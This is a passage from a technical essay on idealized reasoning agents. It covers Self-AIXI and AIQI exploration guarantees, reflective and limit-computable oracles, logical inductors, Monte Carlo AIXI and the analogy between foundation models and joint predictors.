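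Step 1 can fail as well, because conditioning on an action changes the two weights. Let δ be 0.001 in sink or swim, and suppose that under the remaining hypotheses the agent jumps half the time and then swims only 10% of the time. There are two consistent outcomes:

- **The agent stays.** The correct description then gives jumping a probability of zero, so conditioning on jumping leaves only the remaining hypotheses. Jumping has an estimated value of 0.1, and the agent stays.
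- **The agent jumps.** The correct description then predicts that it jumps and swims. Jumping has an estimated value above 0.999, and the agent jumps.

In the first case, the agent assigns 99.9% weight to the truth about itself and still gets 0.5 instead of 1. Making δ smaller does not help. The reflective oracle determines which outcome occurs, which may be why Wyeth suggests that "cooperative" oracles, chosen to favor good outcomes, could make the theorem hold.

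The agent must also keep trusting itself as new evidence arrives. In a deterministic environment, percepts never count against the correct description, but the agent's own choices can when two actions are tied and the oracle picks one at random. The correct description gives each such choice a probability of 1/2, while a rival hypothesis might predict it with certainty. Ten such choices would turn odds of 999 to 1 in favor of the correct description into roughly even odds. The theorem therefore also requires a unique best action at every step for lasting near-optimality.

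Wyeth's post still included the warning in May 2026, and no one appears to have published a fix. Kusum, whose project Wyeth helped mentor, proves results about prediction, but they do not address the gap.

### Random exploration

Kim and Lee avoid the off-policy assumption by making Self-AIXI explore. With probability 1 − τ, the agent takes the action it values most, and with probability τ it picks one of its actions at random. Each of the |A| actions therefore has a probability of at least τ/|A| at every step, even if the agent gives it a low value.

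In sink or swim, with two actions and τ = 0.001, the agent jumps by chance about once every 2,000 steps. After jumping, it almost always swims, which gives it the evidence about itself that was unavailable on shore.

The proof requires a grain of truth for both the environment and the agent's own policy, exploration included. The argument then has four steps:

1. Because of the grain of truth, the agent's forecasts of its whole future become accurate. After enough time, no event's probability is off by more than some small number β.
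2. Any particular sequence of k actions has a probability of at least (τ/|A|)ᵏ, so the average error in forecasts about what follows it is at most 2β / (τ/|A|)ᵏ. With two actions and τ = 0.1, jumping and then swimming has a probability of at least 0.0025. If β is one in a million, the error is at most 0.0008.
3. The agent's value estimates are therefore accurate even in futures it would rarely choose. Its behavior there falls short of the best one-step choice by at most twice the error in its estimates, plus 2τ for exploration.
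4. The agent's total shortfall from the best policy is at most its one-step shortfall plus γ times its total shortfall one step later. Applying this repeatedly gives a sum of one-step shortfalls, and everything more than L steps away adds at most γᴸ. For γ = 0.9 and L = 38, that is less than 0.02.

The shortfalls in step 4 can occur in futures the agent would not choose. Catt and colleagues needed their assumption to control these shortfalls, while Kim and Lee use the exploration in step 2.

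For any ε, a small enough exploration rate eventually brings the agent within ε of the best possible value and keeps it there, with probability 1. Kim and Lee cite a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that, for broad classes of environments, no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can meet this standard when ε is below 1/4.

### Predicting rewards directly

Kim and Lee prove the same guarantee for a new agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction). AIQI predicts the total discounted reward that will follow each action, without a model of the environment. It takes the action with the highest prediction and explores at rate τ. Later rewards depend on how the agent acts later, so these predictions also depend implicitly on its own behavior.

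Delayed feedback complicates AIQI's learning. If AIQI sums rewards over H steps, the total for an action is available only after those H steps. Kim and Lee therefore use N separate predictors in rotation, with N larger than H. Each makes one prediction every N steps, so the result of its previous prediction is available before it makes the next. The extra N − H steps are used in the proof to consider futures of that length.

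The theorem shows how to choose these numbers. For example, when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, an exploration rate of 0.001 is low enough, and it is sufficient to count rewards over 66 steps, use 104 predictors and round each total down to a multiple of 0.001.

AIQI also needs a grain of truth, meaning that its hypotheses must include the real distribution of later rewards when AIQI itself chooses the later actions. A reflective oracle again provides a suitable class of hypotheses, as long as AIQI is allowed to break ties at random.

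### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not limit how long learning takes. For the numbers above and two actions, the proof of AIQI's guarantee uses a β smaller than 10⁻¹²⁰, because it allows for very unlikely sequences of about 40 actions. This is a worst-case figure, and learning may be much faster in practice. The agent also never stops exploring, so a lower exploration rate reduces the final loss but provides less data on actions it would otherwise not take.

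The guarantee also doesn't account for irreversible mistakes, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation. Once the agent has drowned, every policy is worth 0, so the agent counts as optimal. If one of two actions is always fatal, an agent with τ = 0.001 has less than a 1% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

Agents can face this danger even if they never choose actions at random. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that any agent whose shortfall goes to zero in every environment of a broad class has to keep trying everything. Unless the environment offers nearly maximal rewards forever, such an agent is eventually destroyed or so incapacitated that it could no longer destroy itself. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard for Self-AIXI partly for this reason.

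AIQI can also fail to learn from someone else's experience. Suppose it studies the records of a swimmer who often jumped in but gave up 70% of the time. AIQI learns that jumping was worth 0.3 to that swimmer and stays on shore. AIXI can learn from the same records that swimming works and giving up is fatal, and plan to jump and swim. Kim and Lee prove that in some cases AIXI learns to act optimally from another policy's history, while AIQI does not come within ε of optimal.

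In games, AIQI agents that meet the theorem's conditions converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. So two copies that care almost entirely about the current round learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. As with logical inductors, independent exploration leads them to the same choice as CDT.

Thompson sampling is another way to explore. An agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. The agent tries an action more often when it has more reason to think the action might be best, and explores less as it becomes more certain. It can still take a fatal action while learning, such as one that drowns it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) combines this method with reflective oracles and proves that such agents also converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

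### Borrowing data from forced actions

A 2018 model of counterfactuals defines the value of an untaken action through exploration, and uses a reflective oracle to make the agent's prior match its real behavior. Suppose the hidden state is rain or sun, and the agent can take an umbrella or leave it. With a small probability ε, the environment replaces the agent's choice with a random action. The agent sees a code that reveals both the weather and any override, but it does not know which part of the code means rain.

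When it rains and there is no override, the agent always takes the umbrella. If it conditioned on the full code and on leaving the umbrella, it would be conditioning on an event of probability zero. It instead works in three steps:

1. Use the code to infer the weather.
2. Forget the code, including whether there was an override, but remember the weather.
3. Condition on leaving the umbrella.

Overrides are equally common in rain and sun, so on some rainy days the agent had to leave the umbrella, and it uses those days to estimate the value of leaving it in the rain. The agent decides which codes mean rain by comparing every possible interpretation and adopting the one with the highest expected utility. By the model's main theorem, the agent gets the highest utility possible, given that the environment sometimes overrides it. A second theorem covers the accuracy of its estimate for the action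 it does take. If ε is 0.0001, the estimate is within 4% of the maximum utility at least 99% of the time.

The method works because a forced action has the same consequences as a chosen one. If a troll destroyed a bridge whenever an override forced the agent to cross, the agent would expect disaster from crossing and avoid choosing it. The model covers only a single decision and gives the agent the correct prior, so it doesn't explain how an agent would learn these values.

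*edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes a way to value untaken actions without any real exploration. The method uses a series of hypothetical situations in which every oracle answer has some positive probability, but the probability of the unused answers shrinks toward zero. The value of an untaken action is the limit of its values along the series. In the $5 and $10 problem, taking the $10 yields $10 in every situation in the series, however unlikely that action is, so the limit is $10 and the agent takes the $10.

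A comment on the post shows that this method can fail when one choice follows another. A first agent either accepts a payoff of 0 for both agents or passes control to a second agent, who chooses a payoff of 0.5 or 1 for both. Suppose the first agent nearly always passes control, but in the rare imaginary cases where the second agent would choose 1, the first agent accepts 0 with probability 0.6. Choosing 1 then has a conditional value of only 0.4, so the second agent chooses 0.5. The conditional value can stay at 0.4 even as the probability of these cases goes to zero.

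## How closely computable agents can approximate the rule

Most of the agents discussed so far consult an oracle that no one can build. A computer can still approximate some of them, in one of three senses:

1. A limit-computable approximation converges to the right answer, but no one can say when it gets close.
2. A program accepts a margin of error in advance and stops once its answer is within that margin. Wyeth and colleagues call such quantities estimable.
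3. A program gives a useful answer within the time and memory of a real computer.

An uncomputable quantity cannot meet the second standard. If a program could calculate how long an approximation must run to reach any given accuracy, it could run the approximation for that long and so compute the quantity.

All three standards concern the calculation an agent makes after a particular history. Learning also takes time, because even an agent that calculates instantly needs data before its forecasts become accurate. The table separates calculation from learning, assuming a computable environment.

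| Agent | Computing its choice after a given history | Learning as the history grows |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, as usually defined | No program converges to it | Total forecasting error is bounded |
| AIXI with a margin of ε and a different definition of value | Converges at an unknown rate | Total forecasting error is bounded |
| Proof-based agent with a halting oracle | Converges at an unknown rate | Does not learn |
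| Universal prior over actions and percepts, with a halting oracle and a margin of ε | Converges at an unknown rate | No general guarantee |
| One-step evidential agent with a reflective oracle | Converges at an unknown rate, for a suitable oracle | Total forecasting error is bounded |
| Agent built on a logical inductor | Finishes | Beliefs converge at an unknown rate |
| Auction of hypotheses | Finishes | Long-run guarantee for average reward |

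### Exact choices and ties

The agent with a reflective oracle follows its rule exactly, without a margin of ε, and a program can still converge to its behavior. No program can converge to AIXI's behavior. Suppose two actions have equal value, and a program successively estimates the difference between them as 0.1, −0.01, 0.001 and so on. If the program always picks the action that looks better, it switches back and forth forever.

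A reflective oracle may answer at random when there is a tie, so the agent's policy assigns a probability to each action. A program can converge to that probability even though it could never choose one action by comparing estimates. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that a program with the oracle can follow an optimal policy in every environment that such programs generate. A deterministic optimal policy also exists, but programs with the oracle typically cannot compute it.

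Ties matter especially in matching pennies, because a player has a reason to randomize only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same. Wyeth and colleagues discuss a 2001 result by Foster and Young, who add a small random number to each payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players do not randomize and fail to learn to predict each other. Reflective-oracle agents avoid this result because their class of games is countable and does not allow arbitrary perturbations. The oracle also completes programs that never halt, and how it completes them can shift the agents' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal.

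An approximation can easily lose this property. If a program estimates the values of heads and tails as 0.5001 and 0.4999 and picks the larger, it always plays heads. A program that instead approximates the oracle's answer converges to the correct mixture of heads and tails.

The distributions available with a suitable reflective oracle include all computable distributions and some noncomputable ones, and all of them are limit computable. Every computable game therefore has limit-computable policies that form a Nash equilibrium, even after moves that no player actually makes.

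Players who have to learn the game can use Thompson sampling, which is also limit computable under certain conditions. One condition is that the prior weights are computable and sum to 1. The usual simplicity weights sum to less than 1, so an agent sampling a hypothesis from them would sometimes fail to pick one.

### Finding a reflective oracle by trial and error

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* describes a search that converges to a reflective oracle:

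1. Number all possible queries. At level k, a candidate specifies the probability of answering 1 to each of the first k queries, as a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.
2. Test the candidate by running the programs in those queries for at most k steps each. Stop any program that makes a query outside the first k. To allow for rounding, reduce the probability of each oracle answer by half a grid step. This gives lower bounds on the probability that each program prints 1 and the probability that it prints 0.
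3. Reject the candidate if a lower bound contradicts one of its answers. For example, if a program prints 1 with probability at least 0.6 and the query's threshold is 0.5, the answer has to be 1.
4. If the candidate passes, look for an extension at level k + 1. It answers one more query and may change each earlier answer by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹.
5. If no extension passes, go back a level and try another candidate.

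Each test takes finite time. A reflective oracle, rounded at each level, passes every test, so the search has a path it can follow forever. Each level has only finitely many candidates, so the search returns to each level only finitely many times. After its last return to a level, the candidate there never changes, and the answers converge to those of a reflective oracle.

The program L from earlier queries the oracle about itself with a threshold of 1/2 and prints the opposite of the answer. Suppose this query is first on the list and L needs five steps to finish. At levels 1 to 4, the test stops L before it prints anything, so every answer passes, and the search might start with an answer of 0.

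At level 5, L finishes, and only an answer of 1/2 passes. But an answer that started at 0 can have risen to at most

1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 15/32

by then. No extension passes, and the search eventually has to return to level 1 and start from a different answer. If L wasted a million steps before querying the oracle, the wrong answer could survive until level one million.

No program can compute in advance how long to wait for every answer. If one could, the oracle would be computable, and a program could calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite.

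The search is also far too slow for practical use. There are 33⁵, or about 39 million, candidates at level 5 and about 10³⁰ at level 10. At level 10, the test still runs each program for only ten steps. The search doesn't have to examine every candidate, but it has no efficient way to find a good one.

The original proof covers programs that print 0 or 1 and uses a looser definition, under which the oracle may also randomize when a program does not halt. Wyeth and colleagues show that limit-computable oracles also exist for programs with more than two possible outputs.

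### Why this oracle cannot decide halting

With a halting oracle, we can compute any limit-computable quantity to any chosen accuracy. We run the approximation for a while, then use the oracle to check whether any later estimate differs from the current one by more than the chosen margin. If one does, we run the approximation longer and check again.

A limit-computable reflective oracle is weaker, because programs that use it cannot decide halting. The proof assumes that they can and derives a contradiction:

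1. Suppose some program H, using the reflective oracle, indicates with probability above 1/2 whether any given program halts. Querying the reflective oracle about H with a threshold of 1/2 then gives a reliable answer, so programs with this oracle also have a halting oracle.
2. Since the reflective oracle is limit computable, these programs can now calculate the probability of each of its answers to within 1/3.
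3. Let D be a program that calculates the oracle's probability of answering 1 to the query "Does D print 1 with probability above 1/2?" D prints 0 if its estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.
4. No part of this calculation is random, so D always prints the same output, and the oracle must give the correct answer with certainty. D's estimate is accurate enough to identify that answer, and D prints the opposite.

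L does not lead to this contradiction because it receives only one random answer from the oracle. D would have access to the probability of that answer, so randomizing the answer would no longer avoid the contradiction.

Other reflective oracles can decide halting. Every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, including the distribution that gives probability 1 to the infinite sequence whose nth digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. An oracle that makes this distribution computable contains the halting information in its choices about programs that never finish, and it cannot be limit computable.

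### What an anytime algorithm promises

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* compares a program for a limit-computable quantity to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever one stops it. But the program does not indicate how close that answer is to the correct one, and a longer run may give a worse answer, as when the search above backtracks.

Convergence after each fixed history also does not guarantee that an approximate agent will learn. Each new percept creates a new history, for which the approximation may need much longer than for the last. Suppose an agent runs the search up to level n² before its nth forecast. Its forecasts are then computable, so some computable environment runs the same search and always produces the percept the agent considers less likely. The approximate agent never learns to predict this environment, although the ideal agent's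 forecasts become accurate. The same problem arises for any computable schedule.

This environment has to repeat the agent's calculation, so an agent that can compute much more than its environment is safe from it. The usual learning guarantee also covers environments that can compute as much as the agent, including those that contain similar agents.

### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues replace the reflective oracle with one that answers a narrower question. Given a history, a possible next bit and a threshold, the oracle indicates whether a particular universal mixture gives that bit a probability above the threshold. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may randomize. The mixture, which they call the reflective universal inductor, covers programs that can use this same oracle. They prove that such an inductor exists for every universal prior whose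 weights a program can approximate from below, although a prior may have more than one.

The main advantage of the reflective universal inductor is how it handles programs that run forever without printing their next bit. If such a program has 1% of the current weight, a reflective oracle has to divide that 1% arbitrarily between 0 and 1. The inductor leaves it out of both probabilities, as Solomonoff's original theory does. This difference matters little for prediction in a computable world, because the convergence theorem and the bound on total error hold for both constructions.

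The new oracle has two limitations. First, all agents that use it must have the same prior, whereas agents with different priors can share a reflective oracle. Second, for each bit a program prints, it must set a limit on its oracle calls before making any of them. It therefore cannot keep refining two values until it determines which is larger, because the number of calls would depend on how close the values are. A reflective-oracle agent makes this comparison with a single query about another program, but the new oracle does not answer such queries.

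An agent that uses the inductor instead chooses an action within a margin of the best and plans a limited number of steps ahead. The margin shrinks to zero over time, and the number of steps grows without limit. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge to a version of the approximate subjective embedded equilibrium that allows for correlations from the agents' shared past. The proof does not need the off-policy assumption used for Self-AIXI.

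Exact planning would be impractical even with instant answers from either oracle. With two actions, two percepts and a planning horizon of 66 steps, there are 4⁶⁶, or about 5 × 10³⁹, possible futures. An agent that added them up one by one would never finish in practice, even if every probability were available immediately.

### Running times of logical inductors and auctions

Logical inductors are computable, but they have to be slower than the traders they are designed to resist. If a market could calculate its prices for day n in time polynomial in n, an efficiently computable trader could do the same calculation before placing an order.

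The trader could bet on the earlier example, a statement that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents, buying a share when it is true and selling one when it is false. It would gain at least 50 cents each time and could limit its risk by waiting for each bet to pay out before making another. Requiring orders to be continuous does not prevent this, because the trader calculates the price beforehand and places a fixed order.

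The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues published is much slower than this argument requires. It finds prices by trying one list of prices after another. For 20 statements priced to the nearest cent, there are 101²⁰, or about 10⁴⁰, possible lists.

There is also no computable rate at which all prices converge. Prices converge to 1 for provable statements and to 0 for disprovable ones. If we could compute when each price would stay within 0.1 of its limit, we could sort all statements into two groups, with every provable statement in the first and every disprovable statement in the second. No program can do this for a consistent system as strong as Peano arithmetic.

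The auction of Oesterheld and colleagues can take much less computation per decision. In each round, the agent runs a limited number of hypotheses and compares their bids, so the running time is roughly the number of hypotheses multiplied by the time each one takes. The number must grow without limit for every hypothesis to get a chance to bid, but it can grow as slowly as we like.

Adding hypotheses more slowly saves computation but also slows learning. If the agent considers about log₂ n hypotheses in round n, it runs only 20 of them in round one million, but the hundredth hypothesis does not enter the auction until about round 10³⁰, however good it is. The agent can therefore keep the amount of computation per decision practical and still take far too long to learn.

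### Monte Carlo AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) presents the best-known approximation of AIXI that researchers have run. The approximation replaces both of AIXI's impractical components.

The first replacement is a smaller prior. Context tree weighting averages over all models that predict the next bit from a variable number of recent bits, up to some maximum. If the maximum is five, there are 458,330 ways to divide up the possible contexts. The models share so many parts that the program needs to update only six nodes of a tree for each new bit. Simpler models get more weight, but the prior leaves out any regularity that depends on bits further back than the maximum.

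The second replacement is Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of summing over all of them. It takes more samples for actions that have looked promising so far.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on tasks that are modest by current standards: small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of its surroundings. They did not give it the rules in advance. It approached optimal play in several of the smaller games. In Pac-Man, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

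Like AIXI, the program treats its actions as inputs rather than evidence about which model is true. The experiments therefore show that one can approximate universal prediction and planning on a small scale, but they do not test whether an agent can learn about the world from its own choices.

### Self-prediction in place of search

Self-AIXI avoids most of the search by predicting its later actions. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that this also describes human planning, since people make plans without knowing for certain what they will do.

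To calculate a value, a planner has to find the best action at every point in every possible future. An agent that predicts its own behavior only has to average over the futures it expects, which takes less computation because it can estimate the average by random sampling. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, a sample of 10,000 futures gives a standard error of at most 0.005, however many possible futures there are.

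Catt and colleagues' experiments fit this account, but five environments are too few to show how the methods would compare on harder problems.

Meulemans and colleagues have since disproved the conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the off-policy assumption in all but a few exotic cases. They prove that for any fixed number of planning steps, there is a universal prior and a computable environment in which the agent never converges to the best policy according to its own beliefs, even though its prior has a grain of truth. The result covers Self-AIXI, which plans only one step, and agents with joint beliefs about themselves and their environments.

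The counterexample rules out a general guarantee for a fixed planning depth without some further condition or change to the agent. It does not show that the failure is common, because it uses a specially chosen programming language to define the prior. Kim and Lee's exploring agent avoids the problem by trying actions at random, while Meulemans and colleagues let the planning depth grow. Random exploration loses some reward, and deeper planning takes more computing time.

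### Foundation models as joint predictors

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, usually to predict the next item in a sequence. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such models resemble the predictive part of their theory. Each item can represent an observation or an action, so one network can predict both what an agent will see and what it will do.

A network also avoids the endless simulation that occurs when agents try to predict each other by running each other's programs. After training on records of such agents, it can learn what they tend to do and forecast their actions with a fixed amount of computation, though the forecast may be wrong.

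A model can predict actions accurately without following the evidential rule. Suppose the agents in its training data take action A 70% of the time, with an average reward of 0.4, and action B 30% of the time, with an average reward of 0.8. A model that imitates them takes A and B in the same proportions, so it averages 0.52 if the same rewards apply to it. To follow the rule, a program would have to predict the reward for each action and take B, which has the higher prediction.

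According to Meulemans and colleagues, current training methods usually make little use of the model's forecasts in this way. Developers train a model to predict, then train it further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts its behavior based on past rewards. This can work poorly when other agents are also learning, because actions that earned rewards before may no longer do so.

The learning process also differs from the theory. The ideal agent has one continuous history and updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule after every step. Developers train a foundation model on batches of separate sequences, gradually adjusting its weights, and the finished model can also adapt to its current input. Some theoretical work suggests that this training approximates Bayesian inference. But how to train networks that reliably approximate Bayesian prediction with a preference for simple explanations is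 still an open problem, according to Meulemans and colleagues.

They also expect any practical model to lack a grain of truth. A network may still forecast well, but the convergence theorems would no longer explain why, and no one has shown how quickly performance declines as the assumptions fail. In the theory, agents that predict each other all use the same oracle, whose answers are already consistent, but separately trained networks have no such source of agreement.

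The comparison with foundation models is therefore a structural analogy. A direct test would have to check whether a model's forecasts respond correctly to its own actions, and whether the model then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Success at ordinary tasks would not establish this, because an agent trained only on past rewards could succeed too.

### Calculators, scratch paper and the cost of thought

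Another objection is that these ideals leave out much of what makes thinking useful. Suppose someone offers $10 for the product of two six-digit numbers, and a calculator costs 10 cents to use. A person who cannot do the multiplication should pay for the calculator. AIXI would not, because once it understands the task, it can work out which answer earns the reward. It also has no use for scratch paper, since it remembers its whole history and never needs to store an intermediate result.

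Similarly, Meulemans and colleagues argue that writing out reasoning before answering gives an imperfect language model more computation with which to approximate the right forecast, even though the text contains no new observations. An ideal agent's forecasts are already correct given its evidence, so further reasoning would not change them.

Defenders of the ideals can reply that this is a reason to study them. If an agent with unlimited computing power still takes the $5 bill, or stays on shore because it wrongly expects to sink, a faster computer will not solve the problem. Researchers who ignore limits on computation can identify difficulties that come from the decision rule, the prior or the agent's place in the world.

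This reply is more convincing for failures than for successes. If an ideal agent fails despite unlimited computation, the argument can reveal a problem that real agents share, but a proof that it succeeds may depend on abilities they lack. Wyeth and colleagues are therefore cautious about applying their results to people. They note that people have roughly similar computing power and cannot reason about each other forever, and they suggest a reflective oracle as one possible model of how this reasoning ends. They consider the model "at least distantly plausible" because some reflective oracles are limit computable.

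The computable approaches answer part of the objection. A logical inductor can assign probabilities to the possible values of a product and update them on a calculator's answer. In the auction, a hypothesis can recommend paying for the calculator and entering its result, and promise the $9.90 that remains. An agent that faces such problems often enough can learn to follow this recommendation.

In both approaches, a fixed schedule determines how long the agent calculates before each decision, whether $10 or $10 million is at stake. An agent that chose how long to think would have to estimate the value of further thought, and the estimate would also take time.
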